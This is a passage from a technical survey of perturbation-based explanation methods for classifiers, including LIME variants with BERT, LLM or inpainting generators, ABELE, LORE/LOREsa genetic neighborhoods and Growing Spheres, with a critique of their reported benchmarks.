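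Deletion errs in the other direction for "The movie was great". The full sentence gets 0.1 and the 15 versions with one or more words deleted get 0.9, so each word gets a coefficient of −0.1 and "The" looks as important as "great".

A coefficient from refilled text depends on the substitute, because it compares a word with whatever the generator tends to put in its place. If the generator always replaces "bad" with "great" instead of "long", the coefficient doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. If it writes "bad" again half the time and "long" otherwise, the coefficient falls to 0.2.

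### Replacing words with BERT

A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts hidden words from the rest of the sentence. MeLIME's word sampler looks only at the word being replaced, so BERT's suggestions usually fit the sentence better. Harbecke and Alt's method, OLM, hides one word $x_i$ at a time and averages the classifier's output over BERT's suggestions $\hat x_i$:

$$r(x_i) = f(x) - \sum_{\hat x_i} p(\hat x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, \hat x_i),$$

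where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the rest of the sentence. In practice they draw 100 suggestions per word.

In one example, a film review reads "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". The classifier assigns a probability close to 1 to the negative label, and still does when "cold" replaces "forced". When the replacement is "warm", "nice" or "beautiful", that probability drops below 0.001. OLM therefore rates "forced" as highly relevant, while deletion does not. The replacements also expose a flaw in the classifier, because "beautiful, familiar and thoroughly condescending" is not a positive review.

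OLM's scores often differ from those of deletion. The average correlation between the two is 0.60 on judging whether one sentence implies another, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on judging grammar. Harbecke and Alt don't test which scores are more accurate.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, did test a nearly identical method, called input marginalization, and found no evidence that it beats deleting one word at a time. One reason is that a single missing word does little harm. It cost their classifiers 1 to 5 percentage points of accuracy, whereas LIME's samples, which lack half their words on average, cost 16 to 26. (Some of that larger loss is simply lost information.)

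The other reason is that BERT often predicts the hidden word correctly. Its top suggestion was the original word 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset. In OLM's formula, a suggestion that restores the original word adds nothing to the score, and every other suggestion adds at most its own probability. So a word that BERT predicts with probability 0.81 cannot score above 0.19, however much the classifier relies on it. In a sentence about "hot air balloons", each of the three words is almost certain given the other two. All three scored near zero, even after Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights three times.

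Replacement helps more in LIME itself, where many words disappear at once. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill all the gaps in LIME's samples. They then removed the words each version ranked highest, retrained the classifier, and measured its accuracy. Accuracy should fall further when the removed words matter more. After they removed 30% of the words, accuracy was 77.5% using ordinary LIME's ranking and 70.8% using the refilled version's. But the refilled version agreed slightly less well with the words that people had marked as important (F1 score of 0.557, against 0.568 for ordinary LIME).

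They also found that common tests give higher scores to explainers that remove words the same way the tests do. Single-word deletion beat input marginalization when the test deleted the top-ranked words, but lost to it when the test replaced them using BERT.

### LIME-LLM

Mihaila and colleagues use a large language model to fill the gaps.

1. For each perturbation, LIME-LLM picks a row of ones and zeros, with one entry per word.
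2. The language model receives the sentence with the zeros blanked out. It must keep the other words exactly as they are and write one new text for that row.
3. For half of the rows, the prompt asks for words that preserve the predicted class (neutral infill). For the other half, it asks for words that push the text toward another class (boundary infill) and forbids synonyms of important blanked words.
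4. The black box scores each new text.
5. Each text gets a weight, which is the average of two cosine similarities to the original. One compares the words, and the other compares sentence embeddings.
6. A penalized linear regression predicts the black box's outputs from the ones and zeros.

The rule in step 2 keeps each text consistent with its row. LLiMe, a 2025 method by Angiulli and colleagues, instead lets a language model paraphrase freely. It might turn "The movie was bad" into "I hated this film", which changes every word, so the regression can't separate the effects of the individual changes.

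Boundary infill may not always succeed. In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) found that when language models write texts to change a classifier's output, the texts read naturally but often fail to change it. These failures leave the regression less variation to fit, but they don't make it wrong, because it uses the black box's actual outputs.

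Mihaila and colleagues explained BERT classifiers on 150 sentences, 50 from each of three datasets, using 20 texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for each sentence. They compared each explanation with the words that human annotators had marked as justifying the label. The score is again AUC, here the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one (0.5 is random).

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Toxic posts (HateXplain) | Ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) |
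|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM reportedly beats LIME by 34% to 135%, but the LIME scores look wrong. Its score of 0.255 on grammar is far below chance, so LIME consistently ranked the marked words near the bottom. A likely cause is that LIME explains class 1 unless the user asks for another class. In the usual coding of these datasets, class 1 means "positive" for film reviews, "normal" for posts and "acceptable" for grammar. All the grammar sentences in the test were unacceptable, all the posts were toxic, and half the reviews were negative. If the baseline kept the default, its coefficients would have the wrong sign for all the grammar sentences and posts and for half the reviews, which fits the scores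 in the table. Reversing the signs would give LIME 0.745 on grammar, well above LIME-LLM's score.

The comparison with the other baselines is more useful. LIME-LLM has the highest score on all three datasets, even though Integrated Gradients uses the network's internals and LIME-LLM doesn't. On film reviews the lead is only 0.016, which means little with 50 sentences. Using GPT-4.1 as the generator lowers LIME-LLM's score on those reviews from 0.681 to 0.578, a much larger difference than the lead. On precision-recall, a measure that gives more weight to the top-ranked words, Integrated Gradients (0.483) and Partition SHAP (0.455) beat LIME-LLM (0.425) on film reviews.

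An explanation can also agree with people without being faithful to the classifier, which may rely on words that no person would mark. A language model can predict well which words people find important, and LIME-LLM's boundary samples preferentially blank out such words, so some of the agreement may come from the generator. Pham and colleagues' check, which randomizes the classifier's weights, would help test this. If the explanations still agree with people afterward, the agreement doesn't come from the classifier.

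Twenty texts are also a small sample for a regression with one coefficient per word. Film-review sentences average about 20 words, so the penalty strongly affects the result. For longer texts, an analyst can use fewer, larger features. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to whole sentences because perturbing single tokens corrupts the syntax. Dropping a whole sentence leaves the others grammatical without the need for a generator, though the remaining text may not be coherent.

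### Inpainting hidden patches

An inpainter is a network that fills a hole in a picture using the surrounding pixels. Agarwal and Nguyen built one into LIME and called the result LIME-G. The inpainter fills the patches that LIME hides, the classifier scores the completed pictures, and the rest of LIME runs unchanged.

They tested LIME-G on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 pictures of places. On ImageNet, boxes drawn around the most important regions missed the object 26.6% of the time, compared with 28.1% for LIME. In another test, they blanked out pixels in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of class probability. LIME-G scored 0.117 and LIME 0.136, where lower is better. This test blanks out pixels much as LIME does and so should favor LIME, which makes LIME-G's better score more convincing.

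LIME-G was also more stable than LIME. Across five random sets of 500 samples, the similarity between heatmaps rose from 0.55 to 0.65 with 50 patches, and from 0.16 to 0.37 with 150. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute LIME's instability to its gray samples, many of which get a probability near zero no matter which patches are hidden.

Inpainting removes an object well when the hole covers all of it. A classifier identified the right species in 8.9% of 1,000 bird photographs after inpainting replaced the whole bird, compared with 13.3% after gray filling, which leaves a bird-shaped silhouette. But LIME hides a random half of the patches, so parts of the bird usually remain visible, and the inpainter can use them to restore what was hidden. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid only the background, the inpainter painted feathers and beaks into it.

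If the generator restores a hidden wing, the row of ones and zeros marks the wing as absent even though the classifier's input still contains one, and the wing's coefficient shrinks. This probably explains why LIME-G did worse than LIME in some cases, mostly on birds and medium-sized objects. In the examples examined, the class probability stayed high no matter what the mask hid. An analyst should look at a few filled pictures before trusting the coefficients.

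### MPS-LIME and connected patches

Hiding connected regions would give an inpainter less information about what was hidden. *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation* (Shi, Zhang and Fan, 2020) samples connected regions but keeps them visible and hides everything else.

MPS-LIME builds a graph of the image's patches, linking every two that touch. It then creates one sample for each patch, each touching pair and each group of three patches that all touch one another, with only those patches visible. This is meant to keep some of the structure that independent draws destroy, since neighboring patches often belong to the same object. The rest of the image is still masked, so the samples are no more realistic than LIME's.

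Samples that show only a few patches are also much farther from the original. In a picture with 50 patches, LIME's default kernel would give a weight of about 0.01 to a sample that shows only three patches, and 0.99 to one that hides only those three.

Shi and colleagues report an $R^2$ between 0.89 and 0.99 on six photographs, against 0.35 to 0.74 for LIME, and about half the running time. The shorter time makes sense, because 50 patches yield only around 250 such groups. The $R^2$ values are less informative, because a linear surrogate could score well with almost any division of credit among the patches. A classifier that sees three patches will usually give the right class a probability near zero, while the full picture gets a high one. If the fit includes the full picture, as LIME's does, the surrogate only has to predict near zero for all the samples and near the right value for that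 one picture. The reported figures are consistent with this, since the surrogate's prediction for the full picture is between 98.3% and 98.7% of the true probability in all six cases.

### ABELE's latent neighborhoods

*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) presents ABELE, an explainer that uses an adversarial autoencoder instead of patches. As with a variational autoencoder, training pushes the latent codes toward a chosen distribution, but here a discriminator enforces this by learning to distinguish the codes from random samples of that distribution.

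1. ABELE encodes the image to be explained, using 4 numbers for handwritten digits, 8 for pictures of clothing and 16 for small color photographs.
2. A genetic algorithm produces nearby codes, some of which should lead to a different class.
3. The discriminator rejects implausible codes, and the decoder turns the rest into images.
4. The black box classifies these images, and ABELE fits a decision tree that predicts the class from the code.
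5. ABELE reads off the rule that covers the original image and the closest rules that lead to another class. It then generates more images that satisfy each rule.
6. It shows the user images with the same class (exemplars), images with a different class (counter-exemplars) and a map of the pixels that vary among the exemplars.

For one digit that a neural network classifies as a nine, some exemplars look almost like fours but have a closed loop at the top. A counter-exemplar with a gap in the loop is classified as a four.

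Guidotti and colleagues compared ABELE's tree with LIME's linear surrogate, each on its own neighborhood. The tree matched random forests better, while LIME matched neural networks slightly better. ABELE's maps were far more stable. When the researchers added noise to digit images, the maximum change in the map per unit of change in the image averaged 0.38 for ABELE and 1.49 for LIME. An autoencoder tends to discard noise, as they point out, so some of this stability would appear whatever the classifier did.

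The map can mislead for a similar reason. ABELE computes it by subtracting the exemplars from the original image and taking the median difference at each pixel. Guidotti and colleagues interpret areas with no difference as those that must stay the same to keep the label, but an area also shows no difference if the generator never varies it. The black corners of a digit image, for example, would look essential even if the classifier ignored them.

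ABELE can also explain only images that its autoencoder can reconstruct. The reconstruction error on unseen digits was 44, about a sixth of the range from black to white if pixels run from 0 to 255. For color photographs, it was 45 on unseen images but 20 on training images, a sign that the autoencoder had partly memorized its training set. The method suits collections of similar images better than general photographs. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021), for example, applies it to skin lesion images.

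### The generator's influence and price

Even a generator that leaves the kept words untouched can change what they mean. If it replaces "not" with "really" in "The movie was not bad", the row shows one change, but "bad" is now a criticism instead of part of mild praise. The words the generator fills in can also depend on one another. For example, if it puts "cold" in one gap, it may put "water" in the next. Blanking out "hot air balloons" as a single feature avoids splitting credit among its words and makes it harder for the generator to restore the original. If the generator restores a word anyway, the analyst can change that entry in the row from zero to one, so that the row matches the text the classifier received.

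A generator's biases also affect the explanation. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the toxic posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases. If a model softened insults instead of refusing, the neighborhood would be milder than real posts, and the explanation would not reveal the difference. Running a second generator on a few instances is an easy way to find such effects.

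Generating realistic neighbors can be slow. LIME-LLM took 58 minutes for 150 sentences, or 23 seconds each, and LLiMe took 11 hours. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter needs 0.2 seconds per picture on a graphics card and 1.5 seconds on ordinary processors, so generating LIME's default of 1,000 samples for one image takes over three minutes on the card or 25 minutes on the processors. When the classifier runs on the analyst's own computer, the generator accounts for nearly all of that time. But LIME-LLM queries the black box only about 20 times per sentence, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. If the black box is a paid service, the generated neighborhood may cost less.

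## Generating neighbors with a genetic algorithm

Most samplers choose perturbations without using the black box's predictions. If only 2% of the samples fall in the other class, the surrogate has few examples from which to learn what separates the classes. ABELE avoids this in its image neighborhoods by using a genetic algorithm, an idea taken from LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), an earlier method for tables. LORE, described in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018), uses the black box's predictions to steer the sampling until half of the neighbors belong to each class.

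### How LORE evolves a neighborhood

A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidates, keeps the best ones, and makes new candidates by mixing and randomly changing them. LORE applies this to rows of a table.

1. LORE starts two populations, each made of 500 copies of the instance. One will evolve toward the instance's own predicted class and the other toward the opposite class.
2. It scores every candidate and selects those with the highest scores.
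3. With probability 0.5, a candidate goes through two-point crossover. LORE picks two candidates and two features at random and swaps those features' values.
4. With probability 0.2, a candidate mutates. LORE replaces some of its values with random draws from the values observed for each feature. A 25-year-old clerk who wants to borrow 10 thousand might become a 27-year-old clerk who wants 7 thousand.
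5. After ten generations, LORE merges the populations into a neighborhood of 1,000 rows and fits a decision tree to the black box's classes.

The score is called fitness. Write $y(z)$ for the class the black box predicts for candidate $z$, and $d$ for a distance between 0 and 1. The bracket $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The two fitness functions are

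$$\text{fitness}_{=}(z) = \mathbb{1}[y(z)=y(x)] + \bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr) - \mathbb{1}[z=x],$$

$$\text{fitness}_{\neq}(z) = \mathbb{1}[y(z)\neq y(x)] + \bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr) - \mathbb{1}[z=x].$$

| Candidate | Same-class fitness | Other-class fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, distance 0.1 | 1 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.9 | 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
| The instance itself | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Other class, distance 0.1 | 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.9 |

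The last term stops the populations from remaining copies of the instance. Because $d$ never exceeds 1, a candidate of the wanted class never scores lower than a candidate of the unwanted class, however far it is from the instance.

Nothing guides the second search toward the other class, though, until a mutation produces a candidate in that class. Among refused loan applicants, for instance, the score rises only with closeness to the original applicant, so selection pulls the population back toward that applicant. With about 100 mutants in each of ten generations, the search tests roughly 1,000 mutants. If one mutation in a thousand leads to approval, the search has a 37% chance of finding no approved applicant. If it finds one, that candidate's descendants may fill the population and share its accidental traits, and the tree could then split on a feature that has nothing to do with the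 decision.

Neither fitness function rewards diversity. *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* (Zhou and Hu, 2023) lists explicit diversity measures among the advantages of evolutionary methods, but LORE doesn't use one. Its neighbors differ only because mutation keeps changing them and the search stops early.

The distance also needs care. For numerical features, Guidotti and colleagues refer to a formula in Wolfram's documentation that amounts to

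$$d(x,z) = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x-z)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\operatorname{Var}(z)},$$

where each variance runs across the features of a single row. Adding the same amount to every feature therefore costs nothing. The applicant who earns 40 thousand dollars and owes 20 is at distance zero from someone who earns 50 and owes 30, and at distance 0.002 from someone who earns 40 and owes 18. Guidotti and colleagues found that replacing this distance with two others hardly changed their scores, so an analyst loses little by using an ordinary distance on standardized features.

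### Reading rules from the tree

The decision tree gives two kinds of explanation. The decision rule is the path the instance follows from the root to a leaf. Every path to a leaf with the other class is a possible counterfactual rule, and LORE keeps those on which the instance fails the fewest conditions.

In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 follows the path "age ≤ 25, clerk, income ≤ 900" to a refusal. Four other paths lead to approval. Two of them have only one condition that the clerk fails, which is income on one and being a clerk on the other. The remaining two each have two failed conditions. LORE returns the paths with one failed condition. Its count ignores how large a change each condition requires, so raising an income by 100 counts the same as raising it by a million.

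A tree suits the staircase models on which linear surrogates did badly. The bank's model from the first section approves anyone who owes at most $18,000 or earns at least $50,000, and a tree with two splits can reproduce that exactly. This may explain why, on random forests, LORE's surrogate matched the instance's predicted class more often than LIME's on all three datasets (for example, 94% against 83% on Compas), while on neural networks LIME did better on two of the three.

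The thresholds in the rules are less trustworthy. The same-class search moves toward the instance rather than the boundary, so a successful search leaves a gap between the two classes of neighbors. In the loan example, the refused neighbors would gather near a debt of 20 thousand and the approved ones at 18 thousand. If the tree split halfway between them, its rule would imply that a debt of 19 thousand is low enough, but the bank's model would still refuse the loan.

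Guidotti and colleagues checked for such errors by making the smallest change that satisfies each counterfactual rule and querying the black box at the result. The black box agreed with the tree only 59% of the time. An analyst should repeat this check before giving advice. If the two disagree, the analyst can query values between the instance and an approved neighbor, halving the interval each time. Ten queries narrow a gap of $4,000 to about $4.

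### Class balance versus search

Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with simpler generators, averaging results over three datasets and several black boxes. The simplest takes the 100 nearest real rows. The next adds random samples to those rows, and a third also oversamples, duplicating rows of the rarer class until the classes are balanced.

| Neighborhood | Fidelity | Matches the instance's prediction | Black box agrees with the counterfactual |
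|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest real rows | 0.855 | 0.924 | 0.349 |
| With random samples | 0.904 | 0.946 | 0.494 |
| With random samples and oversampling | 0.965 | 0.968 | 0.491 |
| LORE | 0.993 | 0.962 | 0.588 |

Balancing the classes accounts for 0.061 of LORE's 0.089 advantage in fidelity over random samples, or about two thirds. It accounts for all of the improvement in matching the instance's own prediction, where oversampling does slightly better than LORE. But it does not improve the counterfactuals, because copying an approved applicant adds no information about where approval begins. The genetic search adds that information by finding new approved applicants closer to the instance.

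The last of the three measures is the best evidence for the search because it uses new queries. Guidotti and colleagues measured fidelity on the same samples they used to fit each tree, and they used an F1 score, which depends on the class shares. A tree that classifies 95% of each class correctly gets an F1 score of 0.95 if the classes are equally common, but 0.79 if the class used for the score makes up a tenth of the sample. Balancing the classes can therefore raise measured fidelity without improving the tree.

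Balance still helps. Suppose the analyst adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $1,000 to the loan applicant's income and debt. Only about 23 of 1,000 samples cross the debt step, which is little data for fitting a tree if there are many features. LORE is designed to generate 500 samples that cross it.

Balancing the classes also changes the class shares in the tree's leaves, so readers shouldn't interpret those shares as probabilities. If a tenth of the original samples are approved, balancing multiplies the odds of approval in every region by nine. In a region where 20% of the samples were approved, the share rises to 69%, and the leaf switches from "refuse" to "approve".

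An analyst can balance the classes without a genetic algorithm by drawing random samples until each class has 500. This takes about 22,000 queries when 2.3% of samples cross the boundary and 5,000 when 10% do, compared with at most 11,000 for LORE. Random sampling therefore needs fewer queries whenever more than about 5% of the samples fall in the other class. It also yields distinct samples from a known distribution.

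### Merging several trees

LORE's random choices make its explanations vary between runs. When Guidotti and colleagues ran it ten times on the same instance, the features in the rules overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.69 to 0.87 for neural networks and support vector machines. LORE was more stable than Anchor, a rule-based explainer from LIME's creators, but a user could still get a different explanation on a second run.

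*Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a successor called LOREsa. It generates five neighborhoods, fits a tree to each, and merges the trees into one before extracting rules. Each neighborhood has two populations of 500 and evolves for 20 generations, with higher probabilities of crossover (0.7) and mutation (0.5).

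| | LORE | LOREsa, merged trees | LOREsa, one tree refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between repeated runs | 0.259 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Difference between similar instances | 0.123 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| Conditions per rule | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Share of neighbors the rule covers | 0.492 | 0.742 | 0.485 |
| Precision of the rule | 0.993 | 0.772 | 0.998 |

Using five neighborhoods more than halves the variation between runs. In the version with merged trees, however, the rule becomes wrong for almost a quarter of the neighbors it covers. The last column shows a variant in which the five trees label their own neighborhoods and a single new tree learns from the combined rows. It is just as repeatable and keeps nearly perfect precision. Guidotti and colleagues prefer the merged version for its shorter, more general rules, but the variant seems the better choice for someone who will act on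 a rule. (Their appendix gives the merged version a precision of 0.96 or more on three datasets, which is hard to reconcile with 0.772.)

LOREsa also has a new fitness function, which uses the black box's class probabilities when they are available. For the other-class population, the search now minimizes

$$d(x,z) + 1 - l\bigl(f(x), f(z)\bigr),$$

where $l$ is the cosine distance between the two sets of class probabilities. Exact copies of the instance are ruled out. The search can now move gradually toward the other class, because a slight rise in the probability of approval already improves the score.

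The new function no longer guarantees that half of the neighbors belong to the other class, though Guidotti and colleagues write that it does. The refused applicant has a 0.30 probability of approval. One candidate, at distance 0.2 from the applicant, has a probability of 0.55, which is enough for approval. Another is a near copy of the applicant at distance 0.01. The cosine distance for the approved candidate is 0.113, so it scores 0.2 + 1 − 0.113 = 1.087. The near copy has a lower, and therefore better, score of 1.01, even though the bank would refuse it.

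The published results suggest that the generated neighbors can fall mostly in one class. On the German credit data, the average rule covers 87% of the neighbors with a precision of 1.00, so on average at least 87% of the neighbors have the same class as the instance. The average rule has fewer than one condition, so some rules have none. An analyst should count the neighbors in each class before reading the tree.

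The same paper compares LOREsa with a version that generates its neighborhoods at random. Fidelity falls from 0.99 to 0.87 on the Adult census data, from 0.99 to 0.93 on Compas and from 1.00 to 0.89 on German credit. Again, each version is tested on its own neighbors. Stability differs clearly only on German credit, so most of LOREsa's stability probably comes from combining several trees.

Guidotti and colleagues also cite a silhouette score as evidence for the genetic search. The score compares the average distance from the instance to neighbors of each class, and on Compas it rises from 0.14 to 0.54. At 0.54, same-class neighbors are on average less than half as far away as the others. This gap makes the classes easy to separate, which helps fidelity, but leaves the position of the boundary uncertain.

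A test on black boxes with known logic is more convincing. In tables with up to 16 features, LOREsa identified the relevant features better than LIME, SHAP and the other explainers. In larger tables it was about as good as LIME and SHAP when the black box was a set of rules, and slightly worse when it was a regression. The test did not include a version with random neighborhoods.

### Features that cannot change

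A counterfactual rule can involve an impossible change. For one defendant in the Compas data, one of LOREsa's rules is that the model would predict a lower risk if the defendant were white. A judge checking the model needs to know that, but the defendant can't act on it. LOREsa lets the user list features that must stay fixed or may change in only one direction, and drops the counterfactual rules that break these constraints. The remaining rules require more changes, on average 2.2 instead of 1.3 for the Adult data.

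*Contextualized LORE for Fuzzy Attributes* (Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues, 2021) applies such constraints while generating the neighbors. Maaroof and colleagues also replace the genetic algorithm with an ordered search, first in Guided-LORE and then in C-LORE-F, a version for models whose inputs are overlapping categories such as "near" and "far".

1. The search starts at the instance and changes one feature at a time by one step up or down.
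2. It always continues from the candidate closest to the instance.
3. When a candidate's class changes, the search has crossed the boundary and goes no further from there.
4. A second search starts from the closest known record of the other class and produces the other half of the neighborhood.

In C-LORE-F, a feature such as sex never changes during a search, and age can only increase. If the instance is a woman and the closest record of the other class is a man, one half of the neighborhood will be all women and the other all men. The tree may then split on sex even if the black box ignores it, which would make the explanation false. Constraining only the final rules, as LOREsa does, avoids this problem and still lets an auditor see whether the black box relies on a fixed feature.

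The ordered search has no random steps, so repeated runs give the same result. Its accuracy is only slightly better than the genetic algorithm's. For a fuzzy random forest, 43% of LORE's counterfactuals matched the black box's prediction, compared with 47% of Guided-LORE's and 58% of C-LORE-F's. For a fuzzy decision tree, the figures were 45%, 50% and 41%. The search also needs much more computation as features are added. Within three steps of the instance, it can reach 1,561 candidates with 10 features and 11,521 with 20.

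### Unrealistic neighbors and many queries

Mutation draws each feature separately, so LORE, like LIME, can generate unrealistic points such as a 24-year-old with a PhD. Searching for neighbors that the model assigns to the other class may make this worse. If a random forest's prediction flips at an unrealistic point close to the instance, the genetic algorithm will keep that point as a neighbor.

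LOREsa still treats the features as independent, and Guidotti and colleagues leave correlations to future work. They found that its counterfactual instances were an average distance of 0.026 from real rows, compared with 0.067 and 0.166 for two dedicated counterfactual methods. This is some evidence that the suggested changes are realistic, but it doesn't show that the other neighbors are. An analyst could replace the mutation step with one of the generators that preserve correlations.

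When LOREsa evolves ten populations of 500 for 20 generations, it may need around 100,000 queries for one explanation, 20 times LIME's default. Explaining a support vector machine's prediction on the Adult data took 62 seconds with LOREsa and 3 seconds with LIME, and the genetic algorithm took up more than 90% of LOREsa's time. The ten populations can run in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of queries. For a black box that limits or charges for queries, Guidotti and colleagues suggest a version that chooses its queries more selectively, but have not built one.

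### LORE's current software

KDD Lab in Pisa, the LORE authors' research group, maintains a Python library for the method. The library's PyPI page for the June 2026 release, *LOcal Rule-based Explanation*, recommends the genetic generator for most uses and describes random generation as faster but less faithful, though it gives no measurements.

According to KDD Lab, the random generator uses the instance only to detect each feature's type, so its samples are not local. It does include a step for balancing the classes, as KDD Lab's *lore_sa.neighgen.RandomGenerator* shows. Comparing the library's two generators would therefore mostly test whether a local neighborhood is better than a global one, rather than which search method is better.

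In KDD Lab's *Source code for lore_sa.neighgen.genetic*, the genetic generator's current fitness function no longer penalizes exact copies of the instance, so a copy gets the highest possible score in the same-class population. The code selects candidates by drawing three at random and keeping the best, then mutates about a fifth of those selected. At that rate, roughly four fifths of the same-class population should remain copies of the instance before the final balancing step. The tree then has far fewer distinct neighbors than the user requested. The copies also inflate the reported fidelity, which KDD Lab's *Get Started* tells users to read as a sign of reliability. Users should remove duplicates and check how many rows are left.

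Recent work has not settled whether the genetic search is worth using. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) still describes LORE in terms of its genetic algorithm, but other tree-based explainers don't use one. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for asking logical questions about a model's decisions, fits its local tree to a random neighborhood. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) derives counterfactual rules from a surrogate tree much as LORE does, but starts from real training rows with the other predicted class and shows those rows to the user. None of the three papers compares genetic with random generation, so the 2022 comparison remains the most direct evidence.

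## Defining locality by the model's decision boundary

LORE places one of its two populations across the decision boundary and the other close to the instance. Laugel and colleagues move the whole neighborhood to the boundary because, in their view, a local surrogate should approximate the part of the boundary that matters for the prediction.

### Why a narrower kernel is not enough

Some features influence predictions almost everywhere, like those near the root of a decision tree, while others matter only in small areas, like those that appear only near the leaves. Laugel and colleagues argue that LIME tends to hide these local features because it samples the whole input space.

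They demonstrate this with a random forest trained on part of a half-moons dataset of 1,000 points. For three instances in different parts of the data, they drew the decision boundary of LIME's surrogate, the line along which it returns 0.5. The three lines had similar slopes, even though the forest's boundary runs in a different direction near each instance. For another instance, narrowing the kernel from the default width of 1.06 to 0.5 turned LIME's line toward the forest's boundary, but not far enough to align with it.

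A second loan applicant shows why narrowing the kernel may not work. This applicant earns 40 thousand dollars and owes 27 thousand, so they would need to pay off 9 thousand dollars of debt or earn 10 thousand more to be approved. The analyst adds Gaussian noise to both features and fits a line to the bank model's decisions, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

| Standard deviation of the noise (thousand dollars) | Share of samples approved | Size of debt coefficient relative to income coefficient |
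|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.0004% | 10.8 |

The surrogate singles out the nearest boundary only when the noise is so narrow that about four samples in a million cross it. A single width controls both whether the neighborhood reaches the boundary and how much of the boundary it includes. Moving the center onto the boundary removes this conflict, because the neighborhood then reaches the boundary at any width. In a circle with a radius of $5,000 around the point where debt reaches $18,000, the model approves half of the samples, and the surrogate gives income a coefficient of zero.

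A kernel centered on the instance also gives more weight to samples that share the instance's class, because they tend to lie closer to it. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* that this biases LIME toward avoiding mistakes on that class.

### Growing Spheres and Local Surrogate

Laugel and colleagues' method, Local Surrogate, finds the boundary with Growing Spheres, a search from *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017). The search needs only the instance and the ability to query the black box.

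1. Growing Spheres draws $n$ points in a small ball of radius $\eta$ around the instance and queries the black box at each.
2. If any point falls in the other class, the search halves the radius and draws again, until every point in the ball has the instance's class.
3. It then moves outward in layers of thickness $\eta$, with $n$ new points in each, until it finds a point in the other class.
4. It returns the closest such point, $x_{\text{border}}$.
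5. Local Surrogate draws points uniformly from a ball around $x_{\text{border}}$.
6. It queries the black box at these points and fits the surrogate to the results with equal weights.

The original Growing Spheres also has a stage that undoes the smallest feature changes one at a time, as long as the prediction stays flipped. For a news article that a random forest predicted would be unpopular, this left changes in only two of 58 features, both measuring how often readers had shared related articles. Local Surrogate skips this stage because it needs only a location.

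The printed pseudocode for the search contains an error that implementers should correct. After step 2, the code moves outward before it draws any points, so it never samples the layer between $\eta$ and $2\eta$, where the nearest boundary probably lies if the search has just halved its radius.

Thin layers also increase the number of queries the search needs. In the news example, Laugel and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.001 and drew 10,000 points per layer, so reaching a boundary 0.1 away would take a million queries. An analyst can use thicker layers and then refine the result by repeatedly halving the line segment between the instance and the point found.

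Laugel and colleagues write that suitable settings guarantee finding one of the closest boundary points. Finding a close point gets harder as the number of features grows, because fewer random directions lead toward the boundary. If the boundary is flat and one unit from the instance, and the search draws 10,000 points in each layer of thickness 0.1, the first point across the boundary is typically within 1.2 units of the instance with ten features, but about 2.6 units away with a hundred. The extra distance is harmless if the boundary is flat, because its direction is the same everywhere, but if the boundary curves, the surrogate may describe a part of it other than the one nearest the instance.

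### Local fidelity around the instance

Laugel and colleagues compared Local Surrogate with default LIME and with LIME-K, a version of LIME whose kernel they narrowed and tuned for each dataset. They scored each surrogate by AUC on test points from a ball around the instance. The black boxes were all random forests.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME-K | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
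| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

For the four real datasets, the radius of the test ball was 0.05 times the distance from the instance to the farthest data point. For half-moons, the fraction is 0.05 in the table's caption but 0.2 in the text.

Local Surrogate improves on LIME-K by 0.09 to 0.15 on the real datasets. This is good evidence for the method, because the test ball is centered on the instance rather than on the boundary point where Local Surrogate trains. On half-moons, however, tuning the kernel width closes nearly the whole gap.

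LIME-K still draws its samples from the whole dataset, so it may do worse partly because few of them get any weight. The comparison doesn't include a version that samples directly around the instance, as s-LIME does, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from moving to the boundary and how much from sampling in a small region.

AUC is also undefined when all the test points have the same class, so the averages can include only instances whose test ball reaches a boundary. The method's behavior far from any boundary therefore remains untested.

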